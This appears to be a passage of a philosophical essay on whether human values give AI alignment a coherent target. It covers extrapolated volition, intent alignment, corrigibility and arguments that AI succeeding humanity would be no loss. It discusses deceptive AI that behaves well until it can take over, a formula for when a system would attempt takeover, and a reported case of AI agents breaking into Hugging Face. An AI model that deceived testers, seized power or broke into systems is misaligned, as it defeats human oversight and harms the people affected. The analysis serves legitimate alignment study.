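| Direct normative | In moral terms | Benefit to all sentient beings | Moral terms are hard to define precisely and measure |
| Indirect normative | As whatever meets a moral standard | Whatever the true moral theory recommends | Someone still has to find out what that is |

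Most technical proposals aim at human preferences, partly because they are the easiest target to work with. Social scientists have methods for measuring preferences, and machine-learning researchers have methods for extracting them from data. Dale and Saad point out that being easy to work with does not make preferences the right target. With an indirect normative target, developers do not have to choose a moral theory now, but they leave the AI system to work out the ethics.

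The kinds overlap. For example, the neighbours' preferences are psychological, but combining them takes a procedure. One procedure would give two points for a first choice, one for a second and none for a third, and all three uses of the land would tie at three points. Another would draw lots among the first choices. So the neighbours can still reach a decision when the majority's preferences form a circle, but they have to agree on a procedure first.

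Dale and Saad also suggest that the right target may depend on what the system can affect. An assistant that can significantly affect only its owner can follow the owner's preferences, while one that acts for a company or an elected council could follow the combined preferences of the people with a stake in its decisions. A system able to shape the future of humanity should not depend on any one person's whims. Premise 4 is therefore more plausible for the extremely powerful agents the fatalist has in mind than for ordinary AI systems.

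### What people would want on reflection

The best-known proposal for agents that powerful is designed to work with human disagreement, confusion and change. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) suggested that a superintelligence should at first act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together".

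In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Someone who hands over box A has done what Fred asked but has not helped him, because a Fred who knew more would have asked for box B. In a harder case, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. An AI system that can examine Fred's mind finds that he is acting out of hatred, that he believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition, in this extended sense, does not include killing Steve.

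The further a system extrapolates, the less reliable the result becomes, and Yudkowsky named three ways in which it can go wrong:

- Spread is unpredictability. Fred might become any of several different people, each with different wishes.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. Fred would not want a banana if he got one, but would complain if he didn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present Fred, who might find it incomprehensible.

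Extrapolated wishes have more influence on the system when many people share them and when they are strong and clear, so a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one of 60 per cent. Preventing something takes less agreement than bringing it about. Yudkowsky thinks that an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand, might justify protecting the cheesecakes that exist, but not urging everyone to fill their lives with cheesecake.

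The proposal does not assume that humanity would agree. If human wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the system should call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess, so that the attempt would fail "visibly and safely". In effect, Yudkowsky treats the fatalist's claim that alignment has no target as something a system might discover to be true, and specifies a safe response in that case.

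The proposal is weaker on how to extrapolate people's wishes. Someone has to decide which arguments Fred hears first and how far his wish to be a better person should override his other wishes. Yudkowsky answers that people's wishes should also govern the extrapolation, but those wishes may be just as muddled. The proposal also needs an AI system that can model billions of minds and reliably does what its designers intended. Yudkowsky considered building such a system much harder than choosing its goal.

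#### Would people agree?

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, 2025) gives several reasons to doubt that people would reach the same values even with plenty of time and superintelligent advice. One is that people with different ultimate aims can agree for now on useful goods such as health, but disagree once technology lets them pursue those aims directly, much as train lines can share a track before splitting, in Scott Alexander's comparison.

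Some of today's agreement on values also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after intense pressure from the United States government. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Forethought compares them to walkers who set off from the same spot and are still close together after 10 metres, but may be far apart after 100 miles. The comparison only works if nothing pulls the walkers towards the same place. Moral truth might do so, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think it would not be enough. They expect that the true moral view, if there is one, would strike most people as strange, and that people might learn it without being moved by it or prefer not to learn it at all. If there is no such truth, people would have too many open questions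 to settle them all the same way. Even two people who came to believe that only happiness matters would have to agree on which experiences are the happiest, including experiences nobody has yet had.

People might also choose not to act on what they would conclude after reflection. For example, a man choosing a birthday present for his partner may suspect that years of ethical thought would persuade him to spend the money on strangers, but he will probably buy the present anyway.

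These arguments are about a very demanding standard. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people would agree closely enough to create a future with most of the value it could have, and they think few possible futures have that much. It takes much less to agree on which futures would be terrible. The arguments also don't imply that anyone's values are indefinite. If a billion people reflected and reached a billion different conclusions, there would be a billion targets for alignment, and the difficulty would be choosing among them or combining them.

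Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade is the most promising way to combine them. A collector who is far from the richest person alive can still acquire most Roman coins showing Julius Caesar, because he wants them more than their owners do. Suppose most people wanted a pleasant and fairly familiar civilisation, while a minority wanted as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies within reach, and each side would get nearly everything it wanted. Trade would work only under the right conditions, and not for people whose values conflict directly, such as someone who wants a practice to end everywhere and someone who wants it to continue somewhere.

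### A vague target is not an incoherent one

As a target for alignment, "human values" is incoherent if no way of scoring possible futures counts as a fair statement of those values, and vague if many different ways do. Even if the target is vague, one future is definitely better than another when all of those scoring systems rank it higher.

Suppose that fair statements of human values differ only in how much weight they give to freedom, which can be anything from 30 to 70 per cent, with the rest going to comfort. Three futures then score as follows:

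| Future | Freedom | Comfort | Score with 30% on freedom | Score with 70% on freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

Whether A is better than B depends on the weight, so there may be no fact about which of them human values favour. But both are better than C on every permitted weight, so an AI system could rule out C and let people choose between A and B. Human values can therefore guide the system even without a full ranking of the options.

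The system would go wrong if it picked one weight, treated it as exact and optimized hard. If value is fragile, the result could be nearly worthless when judged by the other weights. Vagueness is therefore a reason to build systems that leave choices open, but it doesn't show that alignment makes no sense.

A fatalist could reply that real disagreement is much wider than this. If the collection has to include the values of sadists and of people who want humanity to die out, there may be no pair of futures that every scoring system ranks the same way. Someone then has to decide which values to include, which is itself a moral judgement. *Bounded Alignment* avoids the need for unanimity by requiring only behaviour that is acceptable to almost all humans, but a majority that large could still be wrong about the few people it outvotes. Some parts of human values may also be strictly incoherent,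 as when someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. But a carer would still know that this person did not want to be scalded, despite their inconsistent preferences about drinks.

### Sharing, serving and not violating values

The second half of premise 4 is that an aligned agent must share human values. Consider an elderly woman who loves opera, goes to Mass and takes three sugars in her tea. Her carer finds opera unbearable, doesn't believe in God and never eats sugar. He can stand in three different relations to her values:

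- He would share her values if he wanted the same things for their own sake.
- He serves her values if he puts on the opera, drives her to Mass and sugars the tea because that is what she wants.
- He merely does not violate her values if he leaves her record player alone and never steals from her, as a decent neighbour would.

Most people would choose a carer who serves their values over one who shares them. Shared values can even cause trouble, because a carer who loves chocolate as much as the woman he looks after might eat hers. The carer still needs some values of his own, such as honesty or a wish to do the job well, but these don't have to resemble hers. He also doesn't need a complete account of what she values, because he can ask her.

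Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, quotes an attempt by a researcher named Worley to express this mathematically. Worley did not want to require an AI system to have exactly humanity's preferences, because humanity's may be inconsistent and the system may care about things that don't matter to people. In his definition, an agent A is aligned with a human H over a set of options if, for every pair of options x and y,

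U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y) implies U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y),

where U_H and U_A are the scores that the human and the agent give each option. However, this does not quite achieve what Worley wanted. If the woman gives two options the same score, the condition applies in both directions and forces her carer to give them the same score too, so he could not prefer one route to church when she had no preference. An agent that was indifferent to everything would also count as aligned.

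Replacing both signs with "<" solves both problems. The carer then has to share all her preferences but may have his own tastes where she has none. Sharing all her preferences would make his service perfect. Not violating her values requires much less, perhaps only that he never chooses an option she would find intolerable.

#### Trying to do what someone wants

In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a narrower definition, under which an AI system is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. People now usually call this intent alignment. It concerns the system's motives, not its knowledge or skill. A carer who buys the wrong opera recording because he misheard the title is still trying to do what the woman wants. He would not be if he bought the right recording only to get into her will.

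Intent alignment does not require a list of human values, and it applies to one operator at a time. A system that serves a vegetarian and a butcher can try to do what each wants without settling whether eating meat is wrong. It still has to work out what each of them means, which requires the kind of assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Yampolskiy thinks a machine that precisely followed orders would be undesirable, because human language is ambiguous and people give conflicting orders. He expects a solution to look more like an ideal adviser. Intent alignment lies between precise obedience and an ideal adviser, since a system trying to do what someone wants will ask about an ambiguous order.

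### How human-like do safe motives have to be?

A system that serves people still needs a motive for doing so, and training might produce a strange one. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith responds to Yudkowsky and Soares, who predict that training will give AI systems alien drives. He finds it plausible that advanced systems will have motives that are alien to some degree, but he doubts that this dooms alignment. He calls a motive "human-like" if it is built from human concepts, so a machine's desire for paperclips, in the ordinary sense of the word, would count as human-like even though no human has that motive.

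Carlsmith uses Yudkowsky's terms to distinguish two kinds of AI. A sovereign AI has values so good that people could let it shape the future without ever correcting it. A corrigible AI has imperfect values, but it accepts correction and does not try to take over. Carlsmith grants that a sovereign AI's long-term goals would have to be almost exactly right. But he thinks developers should build systems that follow instructions safely, an approach he thinks tolerates more error.

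Carlsmith's reason is that safe instruction-following depends mainly on how a system judges actions. A person who is honest in this sense rejects an action if it would be a lie. She would refuse to tell one lie now even if refusing led her to tell five later, because she isn't trying to minimise the number of lies in the world. Carlsmith wants AI systems to reject attempts to seize power in the same way.

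Carlsmith compares judging whether an action breaks the rules to classifying images. A program that recognises cats can be fooled by altered images that would not fool a person, so it evidently does not recognise cats the way people do. It can still be reliable enough for practical use, even on photographs unlike those it learned from. Finding the most cat-like image possible is much harder, just as it is hard to find the most face-like image by searching for whatever scores highest on a face detector. Carlsmith thinks a sovereign's values would have to survive that kind of search, while a corrigible system's rules mostly would not have to.

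He also imagines an AI system that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. Such a system is not necessarily dangerous. Two honest people, Bob and Sally, may disagree about whether a bizarre hypothetical case involves a lie, and both may still be trustworthy in an unusual situation that actually arises. The danger depends on whether schmonesty differs from honesty in a case where the system could do serious damage.

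Carlsmith points out several limits to the comparison with classifiers. An advanced AI system, unlike a classifier, might try to deceive the people who test it, behaving well only until it had a chance to take over. A system that could destroy the world would also have to be far more reliable than one that sorts photographs. Strange motives make a system's behaviour harder to predict, too. He thinks relying on smarter-than-human systems with such motives would be "extremely dangerous", and he hopes to use less capable systems to find a safer method quickly.

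Carlsmith based some of his optimism on the AI systems of 2025, which he thought followed instructions fairly well even in unfamiliar situations. The OpenAI agents that later broke into Hugging Face are evidence against extending that optimism to systems that act on their own for long periods. Those agents apparently had a familiar aim, but nobody wanted them to pursue it by breaking in. An agent with a familiar aim and too little restraint can therefore be as dangerous as one with an alien aim.

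### Whether service would survive power and time

The fatalist can accept that a carer need not share his patient's tastes and still doubt that a similar arrangement with an advanced agent would last. An employer, a wage and a legal system restrain the carer. An agent that could take over the galaxy would have none of these. Its principal, the person or group it serves, might also change.

#### When the servant is stronger than the master

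Carlsmith's account of what keeps a system from going rogue shows why power matters. A system weighs how much it would gain from taking over, compared with its best cooperative option, against how much it would dislike failing and how averse it is to the act itself. A simple way to combine these is

value of an attempt = pG − (1 − p)L − I,

where p is the chance of success, G the gain, L the loss from failure and I the aversion to the act. Suppose G is 10, L is 20 and I is 5. With a 50 per cent chance of success, an attempt is worth −10, so the system cooperates. At 90 per cent it is worth 2, and at 100 per cent it is worth 5. Once success is certain, fear of failure no longer counts, and only an aversion greater than 10 would hold the system back.

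A strong aversion to breaking rules may not be enough. Someone who can't bring himself to lie may find a way to cheat without lying, and a very capable system would have many such ways. Carlsmith calls this the problem of the "nearest unblocked neighbor". An absolute aversion might make the system useless, because it would do anything to avoid even a tiny risk of breaking a rule. *Bounded Alignment* adds that an agent that keeps learning could lose its "factory settings" for good behaviour gradually or discard them on purpose. Yampolskiy thinks that nobody can fully control a superintelligence and that partial safety is not enough when human survival is at stake.

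These are serious reasons to expect difficulty, but they don't support the claim that an aligned agent must share human values. An agent needs restraint to keep it from taking over, and sharing people's goals doesn't provide that restraint. Carlsmith notes that the usual argument for expecting an AI takeover applies about equally to a system with perfect values, since it too could achieve more with more power. Similarly, a carer who shared his patient's love of opera might still take control of her money if he were certain that he could manage it better than she could.

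Obedience has a weakness over long periods. An agent that simply follows its current instructions, as Carlsmith recommends, will obey an order to accept changes that end its obedience, whereas a paperclip maker would protect its goal. People can therefore correct the obedient agent, but it will not preserve its own good behaviour for a million years. Other people or systems would have to do that, perhaps by keeping protected copies and resetting any system that had changed.

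#### When the master changes

The fatalist is right that an agent could serve humanity perfectly without preserving present human values. If humanity's descendants came to want something that people today would find repellent, a faithful agent would help them get it. An agent that refused and enforced the values of 2026 would prevent value drift, but it would also overrule the people it was supposed to serve.

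Whether that counts as a failure depends on how the change comes about. A carer who stops driving a daughter to Mass does not wrong her if she gave up her mother's religion after long thought, but he does if he talked her out of it because he disliked the drive. It could similarly be easier for an AI system to change its principal's wishes than to satisfy them. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a system is manipulating or overriding people's preferences if it steers them into situations where they choose badly by their own standards. This test requires an independent estimate of what people want, so it depends on the same assumptions as the rest of their account. It also does not cover a system that changes people's standards first.

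The choice of principal also matters more when a system is more powerful. If a system that could reshape the galaxy obeyed one person, that person would become a dictator, and their values might drift too. Dale and Saad's warning about one person's whims applies to systems this powerful, and developers again have to decide how to combine the wishes of people who disagree.

Carlsmith answers that the first safe systems do not have to serve forever. People could use them to make the next generation safer and to think about what kinds of power any AI system should eventually have. The first systems would have to serve only until people found something better, which might take years or decades. The fatalist can fairly object that this postpones the question of the distant future, but people who still had control and much better advice would be in a stronger position to answer it than people are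 now.

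## Whether it would be bad if future minds did not share human values

Some writers doubt that people should keep advanced agents aligned to human values, even if they could do so for as long as they liked. The mildest version of this view is that it would be no loss if future minds had other values. Most people who publicly defend such a view go further and hope for successors who improve on humanity, so they are not indifferent to how the future turns out.

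### Machines as children

The roboticist Hans Moravec described this hope in *Mind Children* (1988). He expected intelligent machines to take over from humans, and he thought of them as humanity's offspring because they would inherit human culture as children inherit genes. Humans would live off the machines' work for a time. Eventually the machines would leave for the wider universe, and humanity would fade away like an aged parent. Moravec thought people might also join the machines. He imagined a robot surgeon that scans a patient's brain layer by layer and replaces each layer with a simulation, until the whole mind runs on a computer. He believed the patient would survive, because he thought a person is a pattern and not the material that carries it.

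Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for AI to succeed humanity and should not fear it. He considers this succession inevitable because nobody governs humanity as a whole, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent agents tend to gain resources and power. In *The future of AI*, the summary of another talk, he concludes that people should embrace AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". But something can be inevitable and still bad, as most people think death is, so Sutton needs some other reason to welcome succession.

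In a 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton gave a reason based on the history of the universe. Dust formed stars, stars formed planets, and planets gave rise to life. Life spreads by replication, so people can have intelligent children without understanding how intelligence works. Designed minds would begin a new stage, because their makers would understand them and could change them deliberately. Current AI systems fit this description poorly, since developers train them without fully understanding the result. Sutton also said that he is open to change because he thinks the current situation is "pretty bad", and that people should not feel entitled to a good future just because they were here first.

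Concern for AI systems themselves is another reason he objects to controlling them. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he thinks treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, an excerpt from a press essay, reports him asking whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Most parents would not, but they would still try to raise a child who wasn't cruel, so the comparison supports caring about AI systems' values.

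Patel made a similar point when talking to Sutton, arguing that a successor's kinship with humanity is not enough to make it welcome, since the Nazis were human too. Someone who wanted change in tsarist Russia would still have had reason to ask what kind of change the revolutionaries planned. Patel suggested giving AI systems honesty and integrity, as parents try to do with children, without deciding how they should live. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to teach. Patel thought not, but said this does not stop parents from giving their children a good education. Sutton then proposed that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. That condition would rule out a violent AI takeover, but it is itself a value that future minds might not share.

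Others welcome succession only if the successor deserves it. In *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, Daniel Faggella interviewed Sutton for a podcast series about how to define and create a "worthy successor". Samuel, in *Inside the symposium where AI researchers debate creating humanity's 'worthy successor'*, describes this as an AI so advanced that humanity would willingly give up control to it. Faggella's criteria include consciousness and the capacity to keep developing, so an AI that turned the galaxy into paperclips and felt nothing would not qualify. Anyone who hopes for a worthy successor therefore has an alignment problem too, because they need a way to make sure the AI they build is worthy.

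### Hanson's charge of prejudice

Robin Hanson thinks that people who fear AI often "other" it, meaning that they treat AI systems as outsiders and want to control them because they are different. Hanson attributes this partly to prejudice and partly to a fear of change, which grows because nobody knows what future AI will be like. Carlsmith reconstructs the charge as an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

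- Premise 1: People who worry about AI fear future AI systems more than future humans. They think AI systems are more likely to kill everyone, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and more likely to have values that would make the future almost worthless.
- Premise 2: AI systems are not more likely than future humans to do these things or to have such values.
- Conclusion: The greater fear of AI systems is arbitrary partiality towards one's own group.

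Carlsmith points out that difference can be a good reason for fear. If Bob enjoys murder and his neighbours do not, they have reason to keep him away from their children. He adds that people usually criticise racism by appealing to something the groups have in common, such as their humanity or their capacity to suffer. A toy programmed to say a politician's name should not get a vote, because it lacks whatever entitles people to one. Distinguishing humans from AI systems is not necessarily prejudiced. It depends partly on the basis for the distinction, and Yudkowsky and others who fear AI are generally willing to care about conscious minds made of silicon.

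Most of the dispute is about premise 2. Hanson supports it partly by arguing that AI systems will resemble humans, since developers will design them for human social roles and laws will restrain them. Carlsmith thinks Hanson infers too quickly what a system values from how it fits into the economy. Laws that protect humans might also stop working if AI systems held most of the physical power. One commenter on the essay thinks Carlsmith missed Hanson's point that AI systems would not necessarily unite against humans. Clever people could perhaps defeat everyone else if they joined forces, but they don't think of themselves as a side. A similar lack of unity among AI systems would make a coordinated takeover less likely, but it would offer humans little protection if the competing systems all disregarded them.

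Hanson also supports premise 2 by arguing that future humans will differ from present ones more than people expect, because values drift even without AI. Carlsmith is not sure how far they will drift, but he grants the claim for the sake of argument. If human descendants, left alone, would create a world as worthless by present standards as one full of paperclips, then people who fear only AI would be inconsistent. But they could resolve this by worrying about human descendants as well, and people who care about the future would have a reason to do so.

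Hanson answers that people today should be glad that the ancient Greeks did not control their values. Carlsmith thinks this is the wrong test, because almost anyone is glad to have come into existence with their own values. If people accidentally created beings that wanted as much suffering as possible, those beings would also be glad that nobody had prevented their creation. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves, after reflection, would be glad that they had left later values alone. Aristotle, for example, defended slavery. If talking with modern people would have persuaded him that he was wrong, then stopping later generations from abolishing it would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson cannot easily use this defence, because he denies that reasoning had much to do with how values changed. If the Greeks would still be horrified after reflection, their example counts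 against giving up control of the future.

Carlsmith also denies that influencing future values amounts to brainwashing. He imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips. Someone diverts it towards a button that will create Bill, who believes in moral duties. Nobody has altered Sally's mind, because she never existed. Carlsmith is still uncomfortable with one generation choosing the values of all later ones, and he thinks Hanson is right to draw attention to it.

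### Tolerance as a human value

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, expects AI to destroy what humans value because he expects it to create a future in which no one enjoys anything. He denies that he fears AI because it would be strange, and he would count it as a success if the universe filled with artificial and alien minds that enjoyed themselves in ways he could barely understand.

In one of his parables, humans travelling between the stars meet the drones of an alien ant queen. The drones say they would like to kill the humans and take their resources, but will trade because the humans are too strong. When the humans learn that the queen is conscious, they assume she must care about other conscious beings, but the drones do not see the connection. The humans want the queen to flourish in her own way, but that does not make her want the same for them.

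Soares uses the parable to distinguish two kinds of human desire. A man who prefers vanilla ice cream to chocolate has no reason to want AI systems to share his taste. But he may also want everyone to have the ice cream they enjoy, and alien beings to have whatever satisfies them. Soares calls this wider concern cosmopolitan. Although it is about other minds, it is a value that some humans hold and other minds might lack. If he is right, people who welcome strange minds have a particular reason to care about alignment, because an agent without cosmopolitan values might destroy the variety they hope for.

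Such values may be less peculiar to humans than Soares suggests. Nielsen (2025), in *Notes on deep atheism*, points out that many mammals are friendly but that friendliness is largely absent elsewhere, for instance in sharks and amoebas, so it looks like an accident of one branch of evolution on Earth. But he also speculates that competition might often lead evolution to friendliness, and that some aliens might widen their circle of concern as humans can. Even if he is right, this would offer little reassurance about AI systems that did not evolve among companions they needed.

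#### Three futures

It is easier to see what people object to if the strangeness of future minds is kept separate from the quality of their lives. Imagine three futures, and assume that nobody suffered any harm in bringing them about:

- Strange minds live rich lives. Vast beings orbit distant stars and have friendships and pleasures that no human could follow.
- Strange minds experience nothing. Machines put on elaborate shows across many galaxies, but neither the performers nor anyone else can enjoy them.
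- Familiar minds live in misery. People much like those alive today love music and value honesty, but they spend their lives in pain that never stops.

Different standards rank these futures differently:

| What matters | Strange minds, rich lives | Strange minds, no experience | Familiar minds, misery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to present humans | Bad | Bad | Good |
| How well conscious beings live | Good | Empty | Bad |
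| Growth of intelligence | Good | Good | Poor |

Hardly anyone would choose the third future, even though its inhabitants fully share human values, so shared values are not enough to make a future good. The first future suggests that they may not be necessary either, at least if "human values" means human tastes and customs. But a person who prefers the first future to the other two still judges futures by how conscious beings live in them.

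The second future is the hardest case for someone who says that different values would be no loss. Soares describes a version in which the puppets in these shows never say the same thing twice, so the shows are extremely complex. He thinks the universe would still be desolate, because nobody would be there to appreciate them. Someone who valued complexity or intelligence for its own sake might disagree, but they could not appeal to the machines' happiness, because the machines would have none.

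### Might unaligned AI systems have good lives?

If unaligned AI systems would probably be conscious and satisfied, the first future may be more likely than the second. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Matthew Barnett (2024) considers this under total utilitarianism, the view that the best future is the one with the most wellbeing, whoever has it. On this view, whether AI systems share human preferences does not matter in itself. Barnett concludes that alignment could be good, bad or roughly neutral for the long-term future.

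Barnett argues partly that strange goals do not imply empty lives. A man can get real satisfaction from a luxury watch, although owning a watch is no nobler a goal than making a paperclip. A civilisation of conscious paperclip makers might likewise enjoy its work. Barnett also doubts that real AI systems would have such odd goals, because developers will probably train them on human writing whether or not alignment succeeds. Paul Christiano thinks that AI systems may resemble the companies humans create as much as the children they raise. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe, pursuing its own strange version of profit maximization. Barnett replies that such a company could still be conscious.

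His evidence that consciousness is common comes partly from octopuses. Many people think octopuses are conscious, yet their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness arose separately in both lineages, it may arise in many complex minds. Leading theories also tend to explain consciousness in terms of information processing that machines could also do. For example, according to global workspace theory, a thought becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many mental processes at once.

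Soares is less confident, and uses an imaginary time machine to explain why. The machine performs random actions, then checks whether the universe is full of paperclips. If not, it resets time and tries again. From the outside it would look like a brilliant strategist, but it would neither think nor feel. So consciousness is not strictly necessary for achieving difficult goals, but a practical AI system might still need it, because nobody can build the time machine and real systems have to process information to succeed.

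Octopuses are weak evidence about machines, since octopuses and humans both evolved with bodies to protect. Pain helps an animal learn what to avoid. A language model also learns from its errors during pretraining, but it never receives them as an input, so it is not obvious what would function as pain. Someone could therefore accept that AI systems may be conscious and still doubt that their lives would contain much happiness or suffering.

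#### Good lives by accident and on purpose

Barnett also considers whether aligned AI systems would do more than unaligned ones to fill the universe with happy beings. He doubts it, because few humans want this. For instance, most people would rather preserve wild habitats than replace them with data centres full of contented minds. He expects an aligned economy to serve people's ordinary wishes for comfort and wealth. Any new conscious beings would then be mostly by-products, and he sees no reason for human consumption to produce more of them than consumption by AI systems would.

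A long reply below Barnett's essay disputes the idea that by-products would matter much. The commenter expects most of the value to come from people, or AI systems, who deliberately try to create good lives. A simple calculation shows how important this could be. Suppose a galaxy's resources produce 1 unit of wellbeing as a by-product of ordinary activity, but 1,000 units if somebody uses them to create the best lives possible. If humans devote a tenth of the galaxy to good lives, the total is

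0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 1 = 100.9.

An AI civilisation that devoted nothing to promoting wellbeing for its own sake would produce only 1 unit, while one that devoted a fifth of the galaxy to it would produce 200.8. The comparison depends almost entirely on how many resources go to people or machines with that goal.

The commenter gives some reasons to expect that humans in control would devote a fairly large share of resources to altruistic ends. Some very rich people already claim to spend much of their wealth altruistically, and people may become more thoughtful with better advice. Those who mainly want status might compete for land on Earth or the most attractive stars, which would leave computing power cheap for anyone who wanted to create good lives. Barnett answers that AI systems trained on human writing might care about wellbeing even more than humans do.

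Uncertainty about AI systems does not by itself favour humans. If an AI civilisation were equally likely to devote nothing or a fifth of its resources to good lives, its expected total would also be 100.9. But the commenter notes that humans who kept control could later create AI systems with whatever values they wanted, including a wish to fill the universe with happy minds. After an AI takeover, humans could not correct a mistake. This gives a total utilitarian a strong reason to delay giving up control, even if unaligned AI systems might have excellent lives.

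Barnett agrees that aligned AI is clearly better for people alive today, since most of them do not want to die. But he thinks their deaths in an AI takeover would not be far worse than their gradual deaths from ageing. He also considers it speciesist to value the survival of the human species beyond the lives of the people in it, and calls the preference for "human values" over "AI values" largely arbitrary from an impartial moral perspective.

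### Williams on taking the human side

The philosopher Bernard Williams denied that people need an impartial justification for caring especially about human beings. In his 2006 essay "The Human Prejudice", he imagined benevolent, fair-minded aliens arriving on Earth. They are much wiser than humans and conclude, for good impartial reasons, that the universe would be better if they removed humanity. Some humans accept the argument and offer to help. Williams thought it would be appropriate to ask these humans whose side they were on.

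He thought there was no cosmic point of view from which anyone could matter more or less, so his defence does not assume that humans matter more to the universe than other beings do. People judge from their own point of view, and from there the fact that someone is human is an ordinary reason to help them. A woman who pulls a stranger from a river does not first have to show that humans are more intelligent than other animals, or that the universe will benefit.

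Critics can object that racists also ask people whose side they are on. Williams thought the cases were different because racists usually feel they need to support their preference with claims about intelligence or character, and those claims are false. People do not usually need any such claim to explain why they care about a fellow human. But some racists openly value their own race for its own sake, so Williams still needs to explain why species is a better basis for loyalty than race.

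Even if Williams's defence succeeds, it justifies resisting an AI system that aims to remove humanity, but not cruelty to AI systems, because loyalty to a family does not entitle anyone to mistreat the neighbours. It also does not rule out a voluntary succession in which everyone alive lives happily and people choose to have fewer children and more digital descendants. AI systems might also have similar loyalties of their own. Williams could accept this, because he did not expect loyalty to settle a conflict from a neutral position.

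### Norms of a cosmic host

Other civilizations' preferences might affect what humans should value. Bostrom's draft paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) calls the beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale the "cosmic host". They might be superintelligences, gods, civilizations that span galaxies, or people running a simulation in which humans live. Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists, since the universe may be infinite or one of many, but he does not think it clearly likely that there are other civilizations in the part humans can observe.

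Members of the host might have common norms, as countries have the Geneva Conventions. Bostrom suggests several moral reasons why humans should respect them:

- The norms, or some idealized version of them, might be part of what morality is.
- Humans might owe the host ordinary consideration. A passenger who joins a sleeping compartment where everyone else wants the window open has reason to leave it open, even if he is strong enough to close it.
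- If there are independent moral truths, beings far ahead of humans in nearly every other subject may also be better at finding them.

Bostrom concludes that people should build superintelligence to be a good "cosmic citizen", which would cooperate with others and not insist on getting its own way. He thinks this might be easier than aligning it fully with what humans want. One way would be to give it wants that are easy to satisfy. By his account human values are fairly modest too, because people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred. If misaligned AI systems tend to have unlimited wants, the host may prefer humans to solve the alignment problem. But if misaligned systems nearly always end up with the same goal, and most members of the host began as such systems, they might welcome another AI system that shares it.

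Humans do not know what the norms are, so Bostrom suggests asking how moral questions would look to beings with a different evolutionary history, and keeping options open until people know more. This advice is reasonable, but it does not show that the host would deserve obedience. The host's most powerful member might be Soares's ant queen, who wants to kill everyone. Bostrom's mention of idealized norms helps, since an ideal version might exclude that wish, but people then need some standard for deciding what to leave out. The railway compartment example also relies on human ideas about good manners, and a mind without those ideas might see no reason to leave the window open.

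The cosmic host therefore gives humans a reason to be less certain of their own values, but it gives much less support to the claim that nothing would be lost if AI systems had different values. An AI system that ignored human beings might also violate the host's norms, in which case the humility Bostrom recommends would be a reason to prevent it.

### Is there a standard that is not parochial?

Sutton judges AI from "the point of view of the universe". The universe has no views, so a person who adopts this perspective still has to decide what counts as progress, and the history of the universe does not determine the answer. Black holes, like designed intelligence, formed after dust and stars, but nobody thinks people therefore have a duty to make more of them. Sutton values designed intelligence, Barnett considers wellbeing, and Williams is loyal to other people. Each of them judges the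 future by some standard, and so does anyone who says that a change of values would be no loss.

A moral realist can try to offer a standard that does not depend on the history of any species. If it is simply true that suffering is bad whoever suffers, then the future full of miserable humans is bad and the future full of happy aliens may be wonderful. But the realist also has to explain how humans could know this truth, given the debunking arguments against moral knowledge.

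The writer C. S. Lewis thought that one generation also needed an objective standard to shape the values of another without tyranny. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he imagined a small group of "conditioners" who could choose the values of everyone born after them. As Carlsmith explains in an essay on the book, Lewis contrasted a bird that teaches its young to fly with a poultry-keeper who raises chicks for his own purposes. A teacher who believes in an objective morality passes on a standard that also governs the teacher. Lewis thought the conditioners could only impose their own wishes, because they do not believe in an objective morality.

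Carlsmith sees an uncomfortable resemblance between Lewis's conditioners and people who hope to align powerful AI. He suspects that Lewis would prefer moral realists to do this work, because they could see themselves as helping AI systems recognise the truth. However, developers who do not believe in moral truths cannot avoid influencing values by doing nothing, because any AI system they train will acquire some tendencies. Careless training would leave those tendencies to chance and commercial pressure. These developers can still avoid some of what Lewis feared by giving AI systems respect for other minds and leaving later generations free to disagree.

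Carlsmith doubts moral realism but does not dismiss it. He thinks the strongest objection to it is that it leaves people with no clear way to know moral facts. But a similar puzzle arises about mathematics and consciousness, where fewer people conclude that there are no facts to know. He wants humanity to remain able to discover an objective morality if there is one. This would be a reason not to hand the future to AI systems with no interest in looking for it.

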